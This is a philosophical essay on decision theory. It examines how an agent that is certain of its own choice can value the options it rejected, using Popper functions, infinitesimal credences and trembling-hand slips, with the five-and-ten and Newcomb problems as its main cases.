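- The probabilities given a obey the ordinary laws of probability, unless P(not-a given a) = 1.
- Probabilities multiply: P(a and b given d) = P(a given d) × P(b given a and d).
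- Propositions that are certain given each other are interchangeable as conditions: if P(a given b) = P(b given a) = 1, then P(d given a) = P(d given b) for every d.

The exception in the second axiom covers contradictions and anything else the agent treats as impossible. If P(not-a given a) = 1, then every proposition has probability 1 given a. Such a condition is called abnormal, and an abnormal option has no sensible expected utility. For example, if the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10 dollars and each has probability 1 given that the agent takes the 10, the formula for V gives their sum, 15.

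The multiplication axiom implies the ratio formula wherever the ratio is defined. If d is a tautology, the axiom becomes P(a and b) = P(a) × P(b given a). When P(a) is positive, dividing by it gives P(b given a) = P(a and b) / P(a). When P(a) = 0, the equation becomes 0 = 0 × P(b given a), which is true whatever P(b given a) is.

Brickhill and Horsten admit that it is hard to tell from the axioms for Popper functions whether everything that satisfies them should count as a probability. They respond by proving that each Popper function is infinitesimally close to a function with infinitesimal credences. This makes Popper functions about as legitimate as infinitesimal credences, but it doesn't determine which Popper function an agent should have.

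### Two layers for the five-and-ten problem

To see what freedom the agent has, suppose that the 10 dollar bill might be a fake and that a fake is worth nothing. The agent is certain that it will take the 5 and 99% sure that the 10 is genuine. Its ordinary credences form a top layer. It also has a backup layer, which it uses only for conditions that have credence 0 in the top layer.

| Possibility | Payoff | Top layer | Backup layer |
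|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the 5, the 10 is genuine | 5 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Takes the 5, the 10 is a fake | 5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Takes the 10, which is genuine | 10 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Takes the 10, which is a fake | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The agent computes a conditional credence by applying the ratio formula in the highest layer that gives the condition positive credence. "The 10 is a fake" has credence 0.01 in the top layer, so the agent uses that layer and stays certain that it takes the 5. "I take the 10" has credence 0 in the top layer and 1 in the backup layer, so the agent uses the backup layer. Given that condition, the bill is genuine with probability 0.99, so taking the 10 is worth 9.9 and the agent takes it.

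The backup layer could instead assign 0.3 to a genuine bill and 0.7 to a fake. The top layer stays the same, so the agent is still 99% sure that the bill is genuine, but given that it takes the bill, it is only 30% sure. Taking the 10 is then worth 3, so the agent takes the 5, as it expected to. These beliefs are odd, but they satisfy all four axioms.

If the agent had ruled out fakes altogether, so that taking the 10 always meant having 10 dollars, every Popper function on which the option is normal would give it the value 10. That value is not guaranteed if the agent allows even a remote possibility of a fake, a trap or a fine.

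Layers also let a person who has made up her mind rank the options she rejected. If she is certain to take a 10, her backup layer can contain both taking a 5 and taking a 1, and conditioning on each gives it its own value. Jeffrey's convention of assigning 0 gives both the same value.

### Any value from the worst outcome to the best

This example generalizes. Suppose there are finitely many possibilities, and the agent's ordinary credences give credence 0 to an option A that is compatible with at least one of them. Let m and M be the utilities of the worst and best outcomes compatible with A. Then for every number x from m to M, some Popper function agrees with all of the agent's ordinary credences and makes V(A) equal x.

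To prove this, suppose first that m is less than M, and let t = (x − m)/(M − m), which lies between 0 and 1. Now build three layers:

- The top layer is the agent's ordinary credences.
- The middle layer gives credence t to a possibility in which A leads to the best outcome and 1 − t to one in which A leads to the worst.
- The bottom layer spreads its credence equally over the possibilities that have credence 0 in both of the others, if there are any.

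We define P(b given a) as before, using the highest layer in which a has positive credence, and set it to 1 if a is a contradiction. Every possibility has positive credence in some layer, so such a layer exists for every consistent a.

The ratio formula within a single layer yields ordinary probabilities, and P(a given a) is 1, so the first two axioms hold. The multiplication axiom also holds if "a and d" has positive credence in the layer used for d. No higher layer can then give "a and d" positive credence, because it would give d positive credence too. All the terms therefore come from one layer, and the axiom is the familiar rule for multiplying probabilities. If "a and d" instead has credence 0 there, P(a and b given d) and P(a given d) are both 0, and the axiom holds whatever the remaining term is.

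To check the axiom about interchangeable conditions, suppose a and b are certain given each other. Then b has positive credence in the layer used for a, and a has positive credence in the layer used for b, so the two layers are the same. Within that layer, a and b differ only by possibilities with credence 0, so conditioning on either gives the same result. If d is a contradiction, the multiplication axiom becomes 1 = 1 × 1, and a contradiction is certain only given another contradiction, so both axioms also hold in these cases.

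The top layer gives A credence 0 and the middle layer gives it credence 1, so V(A) = tM + (1 − t)m = x. If m equals M, every outcome compatible with A has the same utility, and V(A) must equal that utility. V(A) cannot fall outside the range from m to M, because it is an average of the utilities of outcomes compatible with A.

Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, shows that when there are finitely many possibilities, every Popper function corresponds to exactly one such stack of layers. We can recover the stack by taking the smallest proposition that has probability 1, conditioning on its being false, taking the smallest proposition that has probability 1 given that, and continuing until no normal condition is left.

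With infinitely many possibilities, the correspondence can fail. Halpern describes a random choice of a natural number in which each number has probability 0, but any two numbers are equally likely given that one of them is chosen. No layer can represent this, because it would have to give every natural number the same positive probability, and enough of them would add up to more than 1. The Popper function still exists, so someone who picks a number at random can still work out what each choice is worth.

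In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing yields either nothing or 1,000,000 dollars, so its value for an agent certain to two-box can be anything from 0 to 1,000,000 dollars. Two-boxing is worth 11,000 dollars. The agent therefore takes one box if it thinks the opaque box is more than 1.1% likely to be full given that it one-boxes, and both boxes if it thinks the probability is lower.

### Making the state independent of the act

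The agent that refuses the 10 seems to go wrong by letting its own choice change its opinion of the bill. An obvious remedy is to forbid this. Decision theorists have traditionally required the states in a decision table to be independent of the acts, as the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains. For a Popper function this becomes

P(S given A) = P(S)

for each state S and option A, including options with credence 0.

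Textbooks often define independence by P(S and A) = P(S) × P(A). If P(A) = 0, both sides are 0, so the agent with the bad backup layer satisfies this definition. The agent also satisfies P(A given S) = P(A), because its credence that it takes the 10 is 0 whether or not it conditions on the bill being genuine. Only the version that conditions on the act, P(S given A) = P(S), excludes this agent.

When all the credences involved are positive, the three versions are equivalent. Halpern gives an example with four possibilities in which one proposition is independent of another but not the reverse. Fitelson and Hájek (2017) argue from such failures in *Declarations of independence* that much of the conventional wisdom about independence needs rethinking.

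The constraint works well for the bills. The agent is 99% sure that the 10 is genuine, so it must be 99% sure of this given that it takes the 10. The option is worth 9.9 and the agent takes it.

In Newcomb's problem, however, the same constraint makes the agent use P(S) for an option it has ruled out. Each option then gets its causal expected utility, so the agent takes both boxes whichever choice it is certain of, rather than the one box that evidential decision theory usually recommends. The value of one-boxing also drops from 990,000 when the agent's credence in one-boxing is one in a billion to 10,000 when that credence is 0.

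Imposing independence on the bill but not on the box is hard to justify. If the reason is that taking a bill doesn't affect whether it is genuine, the same holds for the box, whose contents the predictor settled earlier. If the reason is that taking the bill is no evidence about whether it is genuine, then for an option with credence 0 this just means that P(genuine given A) = P(genuine), which is the constraint itself. An agent that knows how bills are made and how the predictor works can tell the two cases apart, but it does so with the conditional credences that the constraint was supposed to supply.

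The agent's knowledge about chances is a more promising source. Hájek discusses the principle that one's credence in a proposition, given that its chance is x, should be x. He thinks this constrains conditional credences whether or not a person has any credence about what the chance is. So an agent that defers to the predictor's record could be 99% sure that the box is full given that it one-boxes, though it is certain it won't. But this works only if the agent would still trust the record after finding that it had one-boxed.

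### Which beliefs the agent would give up

Halpern suggests thinking of each layer as a hypothesis about how the world works. The agent uses its main hypothesis until it observes something that has probability 0 under that hypothesis, and then switches to the next one. The expected utility of an option with credence 0 therefore depends on what the agent would believe if it discovered that it had taken the option. Harper's *Rational Belief Change, Popper Functions and Counterfactuals* uses Popper functions to let a rational person revise evidence she had already accepted.

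An agent certain to two-box believes that the predictor is reliable and that the box is almost certainly empty. If it found that it had one-boxed, it would have to give up one of these beliefs. It could keep its trust in the predictor and conclude that the box is probably full, which makes one-boxing worth 990,000. Or it could keep its opinion of the box and conclude that the predictor got this case wrong, which makes one-boxing worth 10,000.

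The agent might also be unsure which to do. If w is its credence that the predictor's record holds in this case, its credence that the box is full is 0.01 + 0.98w. This exceeds 0.011 when w is slightly more than one in a thousand. The million is so large compared with the thousand that the agent one-boxes unless it is nearly certain that the record wouldn't apply to it.

The agent's opinion of itself can matter as much as its opinion of the predictor. The unlabelled button has a 1% chance of paying 1,000 dollars and a 99% chance of costing 100. Suppose an agent is certain that it won't press the button, but is also very sure that it is rational and would give up any other belief before that one. On finding that it had pressed the button, it would conclude that it must have had a good reason, and might then be 90% sure that the button pays. Pressing is then worth 900 − 10 = 890 dollars, so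 the agent presses and will probably lose 100. An agent that would sooner believe it had made a mistake keeps its 1% estimate, values pressing at −89 dollars, and sensibly leaves the button alone.

### Indicative and subjunctive supposition

In "A General Theory of Conditional Beliefs", a chapter of *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce (1999) argues that evidential and causal decision theorists agree that one should evaluate an act while supposing that one performs it. They disagree about which kind of supposition is the correct way to revise one's beliefs when choosing.

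Joyce illustrates two kinds of supposition with an example. If Shakespeare didn't write *Hamlet*, someone else did, since the play exists. This is indicative supposition, which evidential decision theorists use. If Shakespeare hadn't written *Hamlet*, the play would not exist. This is subjunctive supposition, which causal decision theorists use.

The distinction between indicative and subjunctive supposition gives an evidential agent a reason to reject the independence constraint in Newcomb's problem. If the agent did take one box, the predictor probably foresaw this. The agent needs a subjunctive supposition to conclude that the box's contents would have been the same whatever it took. But indicative supposition, as Joyce describes it, preserves the evidential relationships the agent already accepts, so it doesn't help an agent that has a strange opinion about what its taking the 10 would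 be evidence for.

Joyce says that indicative supposition never forces anyone to revise a proposition she is certain is true. But an agent certain that it will take the 5 seems forced to revise that certainty when it supposes that it takes the 10. Arló Costa, in *Hypothetical revision and matter-of-fact supposition*, reports that Joyce extends conditional probability to suppositions with probability 0, and argues that Joyce's remark about certainty needs qualifying.

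Arló Costa's example is someone convinced that Lee Harvey Oswald, acting alone, killed President Kennedy. This person gives credence 0 to Oswald's innocence, but will readily say that if Oswald didn't do it, someone else did. If asked to suppose that nobody killed Kennedy, he can't make sense of it. People tend to answer such requests with remarks like "then I'm the Pope", which is roughly how an abnormal condition works, since everything follows from it. He gives credence 1 both to the proposition that Oswald did it and to the proposition that somebody did. Arló Costa calls the first an expectation, because the believer can suppose it false. The second is a full belief, which keeps its credence of 1 under every supposition.

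A Popper function gives taking the 10 a value only if "I will take the 5" is an expectation rather than a full belief, which would make taking the 10 abnormal. Isaac Levi made a similar distinction when he allowed that an option with credence 0 can still be a serious possibility. Someone who simply feels sure of her plans presumably has an expectation. A program that has derived its choice from an accurate description of its own code is harder to classify. To suppose that it takes the 10, it must suppose that the description is wrong or that the derivation contains an error, and it may be unable to give up its belief that both are correct.

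### Ranking functions

Spohn developed another way to represent what an agent would believe if its present beliefs turned out false. A ranking function gives each possibility a whole number that measures how firmly the agent disbelieves it. Possibilities the agent doesn't disbelieve get 0. The rank of a proposition is the lowest rank among the possibilities in which it is true. The rank of b given a is the rank of "a and b" minus the rank of a.

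In Arló Costa's ranking for the Kennedy example, Oswald killing Kennedy alone has rank 0, someone else doing it without him has rank 1, both being involved has rank 2, and nobody killing Kennedy has rank 3. Oswald's innocence therefore has rank 1. Given that he was innocent, the rank of someone else having done it is 1 − 1 = 0, and the rank of nobody having done it is 3 − 1 = 2. So on that supposition, the person believes someone else did it.

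Ranks measure how much more firmly the agent disbelieves one possibility than another, while layers only put the possibilities in order. But expected utility requires probabilities, which ranks don't contain. Suppose that taking a genuine 10 and taking a fake 10 both have rank 1. Given that the agent takes the 10, both have rank 0, so it believes neither, and the ranks don't determine whether the option's expected utility is 9.9 or 3. If we add probabilities within each rank, we have the layers again, and we are just as free to choose those probabilities as before.

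Ranking functions handle learning better than Popper functions do. The natural way to update a Popper function on evidence E is to replace P(b given a) with P(b given a and E). Arló Costa emphasizes that whatever the agent learns in this way stays fixed through every later change. For example, an agent might be undecided between the bills until someone it trusts completely tells it that it will take the 5. Its new credences given that it takes the 10 are then its old credences given that it takes both bills. If it may take only one bill, taking both is a contradiction, so taking the 10 becomes abnormal. Hájek's die has the same problem. Once someone updates in this way on the die having landed odd, she must give probability 1 to odd given even, although Hájek thinks rationality requires 0.

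Spohn's rule for learning moves the excluded possibilities up to some chosen rank and preserves the differences in rank among them. We can do the same with layers by moving the excluded possibilities into a backup layer and keeping their proportions. An agent that has learned it will take the 5 then still has its old credences about taking the 10 in the backup layer, so the 10 keeps its old value and the agent takes it. This gives a rationale for the rule that an option keeps the value it had when it was open.

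Popper functions also cover the hiker whose bridge turned out to have rotten planks. The old-value rule fails in her case if she had never given any credence to crossing a rotten bridge. With a Popper function, she can have an opinion about what would happen if she crossed one, even though her credence in doing so was always 0.

### The repair against the four tests

In the five-and-ten problem, a Popper function alone guarantees that the agent takes the 10 only when the payoff is inseparable from the option. Otherwise the agent takes the 10 if it is more than half sure that the bill is genuine, conditional on taking it. The condition for taking one box in Newcomb's problem is much easier to meet, since the agent needs very little trust in the predictor. No rule considered here guarantees both verdicts for every agent, since independence guarantees that the agent takes the 10 but gives up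 the million in Newcomb's problem.

Popper functions give a better account of where the option's value comes from than a default does, because the value follows from what the agent would believe if it found it had taken the option, and the theorist doesn't have to pick a number. The agent's unconditional credences don't fix those beliefs, though. Two agents can agree in all of them and disagree about whether to take the 10, without either violating an axiom. People who think rationality requires more than coherence will say that one of them is unreasonable. That is very plausible for someone who thinks a bill becomes a fake when she reaches for it, but the objection to her then rests on that further requirement, not on the Popper axioms.

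Accuracy depends partly on whether the agent can check the relevant state before it chooses. Evidence affects the backup layer. If a bank clerk examines the $10 bill and the agent becomes certain that it is genuine, then given this and its taking the bill, the agent is certain of getting $10, whatever its backup layer was like before. So an agent that wrongly values the bill at $3 can correct the mistake without taking it. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can't look inside the closed box before choosing. It could learn from other people who were sure they would two-box and then took one box, if it regards them as relevantly like itself. Otherwise, it keeps taking both boxes and never sees evidence that its estimate of one-boxing was wrong.

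## What changes if the credence is infinitesimal instead of zero?

Popper functions replace the ratio formula because it fails when the condition has credence 0. One can instead keep the formula and deny that an agent should ever give credence 0 to an option it could take. An agent that is sure it will take the 5 would still give taking the 10 an infinitesimal credence, which is positive but smaller than every positive real number. Division by an infinitesimal is defined, so Jeffrey's formula gives the option a value.

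### Numbers smaller than every positive real

No real number is infinitesimal, because half of any positive real is a smaller positive real, so we have to add new numbers. The simplest way is to add a single number ε, defined as greater than 0 and less than every positive real, and then whatever else arithmetic requires, such as 2ε, ε² and 1/ε. 1/ε is larger than every real. ε² is infinitesimal even compared with ε, since ε²/ε = ε, so a trillion times ε² is still less than ε.

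Every finite number in this system has exactly one closest real number, called its standard part. The standard part of 10 − 3ε is 10, and that of 7ε is 0. A ratio of two infinitesimals can have any size. For example, 2ε/ε is 2, ε²/ε has standard part 0, and ε/ε² is infinite, so it has no standard part.

In the 1960s the logician Abraham Robinson proved that a much richer number system exists, the hyperreals. He took all the true sentences about real numbers in a certain formal language and added a new constant c, along with the claims that c is greater than 0 and less than each positive real. Any finite set of these sentences is true if c is a small enough positive real number. By the compactness theorem of logic, there is then a number system in which all of them are true at once. In that system, c is infinitesimal and the usual laws of arithmetic still hold.

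### The case for regularity

David Lewis and Brian Skyrms wanted infinitesimal credences so that they could defend regularity, the requirement that every possibility receive positive credence. Hájek rejects regularity but grants that common sense supports some version of it. Easwaran (2014) rejects four arguments for regularity in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*.

Lewis first argues that a rational agent should be able to learn anything that isn't a contradiction. If learning means conditioning, and the ratio formula defines conditioning, she can't learn anything to which she gives credence 0. Easwaran replies that there are other accounts of conditional credence, such as Popper's, and that nobody has shown we must use the ratio formula.

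Lewis also thought that credence 0 makes people stubborn, because a proposition with credence 0 stays there when they learn anything to which they gave positive credence. Easwaran points out that infinitesimals barely help. Suppose an agent's credence in taking the 10 is ε, and it learns something to which it gave credence 0.01. Its new credence in taking the 10 is at most 100ε, which is still infinitesimal. For that credence to stop being infinitesimal, the agent has to learn something to which it gave infinitesimal credence.

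Skyrms's own argument concerns betting. If my credence in a proposition is 0, I should apparently think it fair to give away a ticket that pays the holder 1 dollar if the proposition is true. But then I could lose a dollar and couldn't gain anything. Easwaran answers that credences determine only which prices are favorable. At the price where the expected gain is 0, an agent may decide on other grounds, such as the fact that it could lose and couldn't win.

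The last argument is that only impossible events should get credence 0. An agent that is sure it will take the 5 is still more confident that it will take the 10 than that it will take both bills, which the rules make impossible, so it shouldn't assign these two outcomes the same credence. Easwaran thinks that conditional credences can express the difference. A Popper function can give probability 1 to the agent taking the 10 and 0 to its taking both, conditional on its doing one or the other.

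I think his replies are partly right, because each argument shows that a credence of 0 doesn't fully describe the agent's opinion, and conditional credences could supply the rest.

Regularity sometimes requires an infinitesimal credence because every positive real number is too large. If a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a board, the probability that it hits the line dividing the board in half is below 1/n for every n, because the line lies inside a strip that is one nth as wide as the board and has probability 1/n. If hitting the line is possible, regularity therefore requires an infinitesimal credence that the dart will hit it. When there are only two bills, a credence of one in a billion that the agent will take the other bill would also satisfy regularity, but an infinitesimal lets the agent be as sure as possible about its choice without giving the other bill a credence of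 0.

### The 10 gets its value back

Suppose an agent gives infinitesimal credence ε to taking the 10, which always yields $10, and the rest to taking the 5, which always yields $5. Taking the 10 then has desirability 10ε/ε = 10 and taking the 5 has desirability 5(1 − ε)/(1 − ε) = 5, so the agent takes the 10. If its credence in taking the 10 were exactly 0, it could value the 10 at less than 5 and take the 5, as it expected to. Regularity rules this out by requiring nonzero credence in every option. The only credences that fit the agent's choice are those that make taking the 10 almost certain.

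What changes depends on how the agent turns values into a choice. The multiplying rule based on Skyrms's account of deliberation doubles the odds of taking the 10 each round. Odds that start at ε are about a billion times ε after thirty rounds, and they remain infinitesimal after any finite number of rounds. The agent calculates every round that the 10 is worth twice as much as the 5, but it remains practically certain that it will take the 5. An agent that compares the two values once and acts on the result takes the 10.

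### A freak result

Now suppose that when the agent takes the 10, a gust of wind might blow the bill into a fire, leaving the agent with nothing. The table shows the credences of two agents who are both practically certain to take the 5.

| Possibility | Payoff | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the 5 | 5 | 1 − ε − ε² | 1 − ε − ε² |
| Takes the 10 and keeps it | 10 | ε | ε² |
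| Takes the 10 and loses it to the wind | 0 | ε² | ε |

For the first agent, the desirability of taking the 10 is

10ε/(ε + ε²) = 10/(1 + ε)

which is infinitesimally less than 10. For the second, it is

10ε²/(ε + ε²) = 10ε/(1 + ε)

which is infinitesimally more than 0. The first agent takes the 10 and the second takes the 5. Both satisfy regularity, because both give every possibility a positive credence, and their credences in taking the 10 are exactly the same.

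The two agents differ only in the ratio between two infinitesimals. If an agent thinks the gust is k times as likely as the normal result, given that it takes the 10, it values that option at 10/(1 + k). This is 9.9 if k is 1/99, and 5 if k is 1. The agent takes the 10 if k is less than 1. Regularity requires both credences to be positive but doesn't constrain k.

The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent is practically certain that the predictor never makes mistakes and that it will itself take both boxes. It gives infinitesimal credence a to one-boxing and finding the million, and infinitesimal credence b to one-boxing and finding nothing. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000 × a/(a + b), and two-boxing is worth 1,000 up to an infinitesimal, so the agent takes one box if b is less than 999 times a. One-boxing is worth about a million if a is ε and b is ε², but about nothing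 if a is ε² and b is ε.

Infinitesimals do make it easier to describe what is wrong with the second agent in the table. Suppose its credence in a gust is one in a million if it takes the 5. Its overall credence in a gust is then also about one in a million. Its credence that it takes the 10 and a gust comes is ε, which is nearly its whole credence in taking the 10. The textbook test of independence compares this with its credence in a gust times its credence in taking the 10, which is only about a millionth of ε, so the agent fails. It would have passed if its credence in taking the 10 were exactly 0, because both numbers would be 0. Halpern notes that the usual definitions of independence agree again once the credences are infinitesimal. But if we require states to be independent of acts, the agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, just as it did with a Popper function.

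### Why infinitesimals and Popper functions give the same values

The freak result corresponds exactly to the backup layers of a Popper function. We can turn the layers into infinitesimal credences by mixing them, with infinitesimal weights on the lower layers. With three layers, the top one gets weight 1 − ε − ε², the middle one ε and the bottom one ε². Suppose the agent that is certain it will take the 5 has a backup layer that makes the 10 genuine with probability 0.99. After mixing, its credence in taking a genuine 10 is 0.99ε and its credence in taking a fake is 0.01ε. Dividing by ε, its total credence in taking the 10, gives back 0.99 and 0.01, so taking the 10 is still worth 9.9.

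To get a Popper function from infinitesimal credences, we calculate the conditional credences by the ratio formula and keep only their standard parts. The result always satisfies Popper's axioms. For example, the multiplication axiom holds because the standard part of a product of finite numbers is the product of their standard parts. Vann McGee proved in 1994 that every Popper function comes from some assignment of infinitesimal credences in this way, and Halpern proved a generalization.

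The any-value result for Popper functions applies here too, up to an infinitesimal. Regularity also ensures that no possible option is abnormal, so every option has some expected utility.

McGee concluded that the two approaches amount to the same thing. Halpern disagrees, because taking the standard part discards differences that can affect a choice.

### What infinitesimals can record about ties

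Suppose you think a coin is infinitesimally more likely to land heads than tails, so your credences are 1/2 + ε and 1/2 − ε. You then prefer a ticket that pays 1 dollar on heads to one that pays 1 dollar on tails. But if the prize on tails rises by any real amount, even a thousandth of a cent, you prefer the tails ticket. Halpern shows that no Popper function can produce this pattern. Its conditional credences are real numbers, so heads and tails must each get exactly 1/2, which would make you indifferent between the two 1-dollar tickets.

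The economists Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel described such preferences in 1991 using lexicographic probability systems, which are sequences of ordinary probability functions. An agent compares two gambles by their expected utilities under the first function, and uses each later function only if all the earlier ones give a tie. In the coin example, the first function gives heads 1/2 and the second gives it 1. A Popper function's layers can't both give heads positive credence, because a possibility with positive credence in one layer has credence 0 in all the others.

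Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel showed that a lexicographic system can represent a person's preferences over gambles exactly when infinitesimal credences can. As Halpern reads their result, the infinitesimal credences might depend on the person's utilities. He proves that when there are finitely many possibilities, the same credences work for all utilities. With infinitely many, some infinitesimal credences match no lexicographic system. For example, if someone picks a natural number at random, we can give each number the same infinitesimal credence ε.

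Ties matter to someone who wants to rank the options she rejected. Suppose an agent is practically certain to take the 5, and there are two 10 dollar bills, one on the left and one on the right. Each might blow into the fire. Here are two ways to assign its credences, with the rest going to the 5:

| Possibility | First assignment | Second assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the left bill and keeps it | ε | ε |
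| Takes the right bill and keeps it | ε² | ε³ |
| Takes the left bill and loses it | ε³ | ε⁵ |
| Takes the right bill and loses it | ε⁵ | ε⁶ |

Each bill is worth 10 up to an infinitesimal, so a Popper function makes the agent indifferent between them. In the first assignment, the chance of losing the left bill, given that the agent takes it, is about ε², and the chance of losing the right one is about ε³, so the right bill is slightly better. In the second assignment, they are about ε⁴ and ε³, so the left bill is slightly better.

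The two assignments are equivalent by Halpern's definition. In both, each possibility is infinitely less likely than the one above it, so they rank all gambles with real payoffs in the same way. But an evidential agent instead compares its average payoff in the cases where it takes the left bill with its average payoff in the cases where it takes the right one, and these averages depend on how many times smaller each infinitesimal is than the one before it. It is hard to believe that anyone has opinions this precise, but they only affect comparisons between options whose values differ by less than any real amount.

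### Williamson's coins

The best-known objection to infinitesimal credences, due to Timothy Williamson, is about a fair coin that someone tosses once a second forever. The chance that every toss lands heads, x, is less than 1/2ⁿ for every n, so it is either 0 or infinitesimal. If someone starts tossing a second fair coin one second later, the chance that it always lands heads should also be x, since the starting time makes no difference. The second coin's tosses happen at the same times as the first coin's tosses from its second toss on, so the chance that the first coin lands heads on all of those tosses should be x too. For the first coin to always land heads, it must do this and also land heads on its first toss, which has a chance of 1/2. So x = x/2, which means x is 0.

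A defender of infinitesimals has to say that one of these sequences is more likely than another that looks just like it. Easwaran reports that Ruth Weintraub accepts this and holds that the second coin is more likely than the first to land heads every time. Her position is consistent, though it seems odd that a one-second delay would make a difference.

Easwaran shows that one calculation of x, which might seem to answer Williamson, leads to a contradiction. The hyperreals include infinite whole numbers, and if N is one of them, a coin that lands heads on its first N tosses lands heads on all the ordinary ones. The chance of heads on the first N tosses is 1/2ᴺ, so x must be at least 1/2ᴺ. But for any infinitesimal, we can pick an infinite N small enough that 1/2ᴺ is larger than it. So x would have to be larger than every infinitesimal and smaller than every positive real, and there is no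 such number. The calculation fails because the ordinary whole numbers don't form a set within the hyperreal system, so we can't use that system to calculate the chance of an event that involves exactly those tosses.

Williamson's argument doesn't apply to the five-and-ten problem, because the problem has no infinite sequence in it and we can assign ε and ε² to its possibilities without contradicting any symmetry. But the argument can apply to other choices between two bills. Suppose an agent will take the 10 if and only if a coin lands heads on every one of infinitely many tosses, which a machine completes before noon by tossing faster and faster. The agent's credence in taking the 10 is then its credence that every toss lands heads. If Williamson is right, this credence is 0, and the value of taking the 10 is 0/0 again.

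### Which infinitesimal?

Hájek complains that infinitesimal credences are "ineffable". The proof that the hyperreals exist uses the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees that certain objects exist without giving a way to describe them. There are many systems of hyperreals, and we can't single one out. So when a philosopher says that the probability of hitting the equator is ε, Hájek thinks nobody can say which number ε is.

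Easwaran argues that people are very unlikely to have hyperreal credences. A person's credences depend on physical facts, and physical quantities are real numbers. So if she had hyperreal credences, there would be a function that takes real numbers and returns hyperreals. But standard set theory without the axiom of choice can't prove that such a function exists, and Easwaran thinks it very unlikely that the relation between brains and beliefs is so complicated that its existence depends on this axiom. He admits that someone could reject his assumptions about minds or physics, but says that they should have a better reason than wanting to save regularity.

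Neither objection seems serious when there are finitely many possibilities. We don't need the hyperreals, because Halpern's results hold in the smaller system we get by adding one ε to the reals. We can write down every number in that system and say which of two is larger, without the axiom of choice. Easwaran explicitly limits his conclusion to Robinson's hyperreals. It also doesn't matter which number ε is. An agent that gives credence 5ε to keeping the 10 and 5ε² to losing it values taking the 10 exactly as the first agent in the gust example does.

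Hájek also objects that infinitesimals conflict with countable additivity, the standard axiom for adding the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive propositions. Halpern restores a version of the axiom by taking limits separately for the real part, the multiple of ε, the multiple of ε², and so on. The conflict doesn't arise when there are only finitely many possibilities.

Easwaran also complains that using infinitesimals creates distinctions that don't correspond to anything in the agent's state of mind, and this complaint does apply to the left and right bills. For a tie between heads and tails, one could reply that a person who always picks heads, but would switch for any extra payment at all, does have a state of mind that corresponds to the distinction. I can't think of a similar reply for the difference between ε³ and ε⁵ in the case of the two bills.

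### Certainty that regularity allows

Even if infinitesimals are unobjectionable, regularity may not apply to options an agent is certain it won't choose. Easwaran states regularity as a rule about what is possible as far as the agent is concerned. If an agent is certain that it won't take the 10, it takes the 5 in every possibility it recognizes, so regularity permits a credence of 0 in taking the 10. To require a positive credence, we need the further claim that an agent should never be certain that it won't do something it is able to do. Easwaran treats claims that link different kinds of possibility as separate from regularity. The further claim would also mean that no rational agent could be certain it will take the 5 while being able to take the 10, which is the case we started with.

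Even if the agent has followed regularity so far, its credence in taking the 10 becomes exactly 0 when it conditions on a completely trusted source's word that it will take the 5. Hájek concludes that anyone who accepts regularity must regard ordinary conditioning as irrational. He adds that they must also regard an omniscient being as irrational, because it would be certain which possibility is actual.

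Jeffrey proposed a learning rule that avoids this. It lets the agent raise its credence in taking the 5 to 1 − ε instead of 1, and doesn't change its credences conditional on each option. If the agent was 99% sure that the 10 was genuine, given that it took the 10, it still is. So taking the 10 keeps the expected utility it had before the update, this time without a special rule to preserve it. But the agent has to treat its trusted source as very slightly fallible.

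A program that knows its own code is a harder case. If the code takes the 5, then "this code takes the 10" is mathematically false, like "7 is even", and the usual version of regularity allows credence 0 in contradictions. The program can have a positive credence in taking the 10 only if it thinks its description of itself might be wrong or the computer might malfunction. Taking the 10 is then worth whatever the program expects in those circumstances. As with the agent that would take the 10 only if cosmic rays hit it, the cost of repairs can make the 5 look better, whether the credence in a malfunction is one in a billion or infinitesimal.

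## What if the agent allows for slips in carrying out its choice?

Someone who has settled on the 5 dollar bill might still pick up the 10 by mistake. If she allows for such slips, her credence in taking the 10 is a small positive real number, so the ratio formula works without infinitesimals. Game theorists have used this device since the 1970s. They shrink the chance of a slip to 0 and keep the results that hold in the limit.

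### Selten's trembling hand

In *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, the economist Selten (1975) used slips to solve a problem in game theory that resembles the evidential agent's. Suppose Ann can keep 1 dollar or give the move to Ben, who then decides whether each of them gets 2 dollars or neither gets anything. If Ben plans to choose nothing for both, Ann should keep her dollar. Ben then loses nothing by his plan, because he never has to carry it out. Neither can gain by changing plans alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But even a tiny chance that Ann gives Ben the move by mistake makes his plan a bad one. He should plan to choose 2 dollars each, and Ann, expecting this, should give him the move on purpose.

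In Selten's model of the mistakes, as Van Damme (1991) describes it in *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium*, there is a small chance of "momentary insanity" whenever a player has to move. During such a lapse, some unspecified psychological mechanism selects the move and gives every available move a positive chance. Lapses at different points in the game are independent of each other. Selten then lets the chance of a lapse go to 0, which in his words treats "complete rationality as a limiting case of incomplete rationality".

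An evidential agent can use the same method. Let P_e be its credences if the chance of a slip is e. The desirability of an option is then

V(A) = limit, as e goes to 0, of the sum over outcomes o of u(o) × P_e(o and A) / P_e(A)

Suppose the agent has chosen the 5, so its credence in taking the 10 is e. As with an infinitesimal credence, taking the 10 is worth 10 and taking the 5 is worth 5. These values are the same for every positive e, so they are also the limits as e goes to 0. The agent therefore changes its mind and takes the 10. An agent that has chosen the 10 keeps its choice, so the only stable belief is that it will take the 10. This argument uses the instability that *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* points out.

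Kreps and Wilson used a similar definition in game theory to say what a player should believe if the game reaches a point she was certain it wouldn't reach. As van Damme describes it, they require her beliefs there to be the limit of ordinary conditional probabilities along some sequence of strategies in which every move has a positive chance. But they doubted whether this was the right requirement. They explain where such beliefs come from without mentioning slips. The player forms another hypothesis about how the game has gone so far, much like an agent that turns to the backup layer of a Popper function.

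If the agent may imagine any slips it likes, it can imagine taking the 10 by mistake mainly when the bill is a fake, and the limit is then as unconstrained as the value a Popper function gives. Selten's story about lapses suggests a restriction. A lapse of the hand has nothing to do with the bill, so taking the 10 by mistake shouldn't change the agent's opinion about whether the bill is genuine.

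### Does a perfectly rational agent have to imagine slipping?

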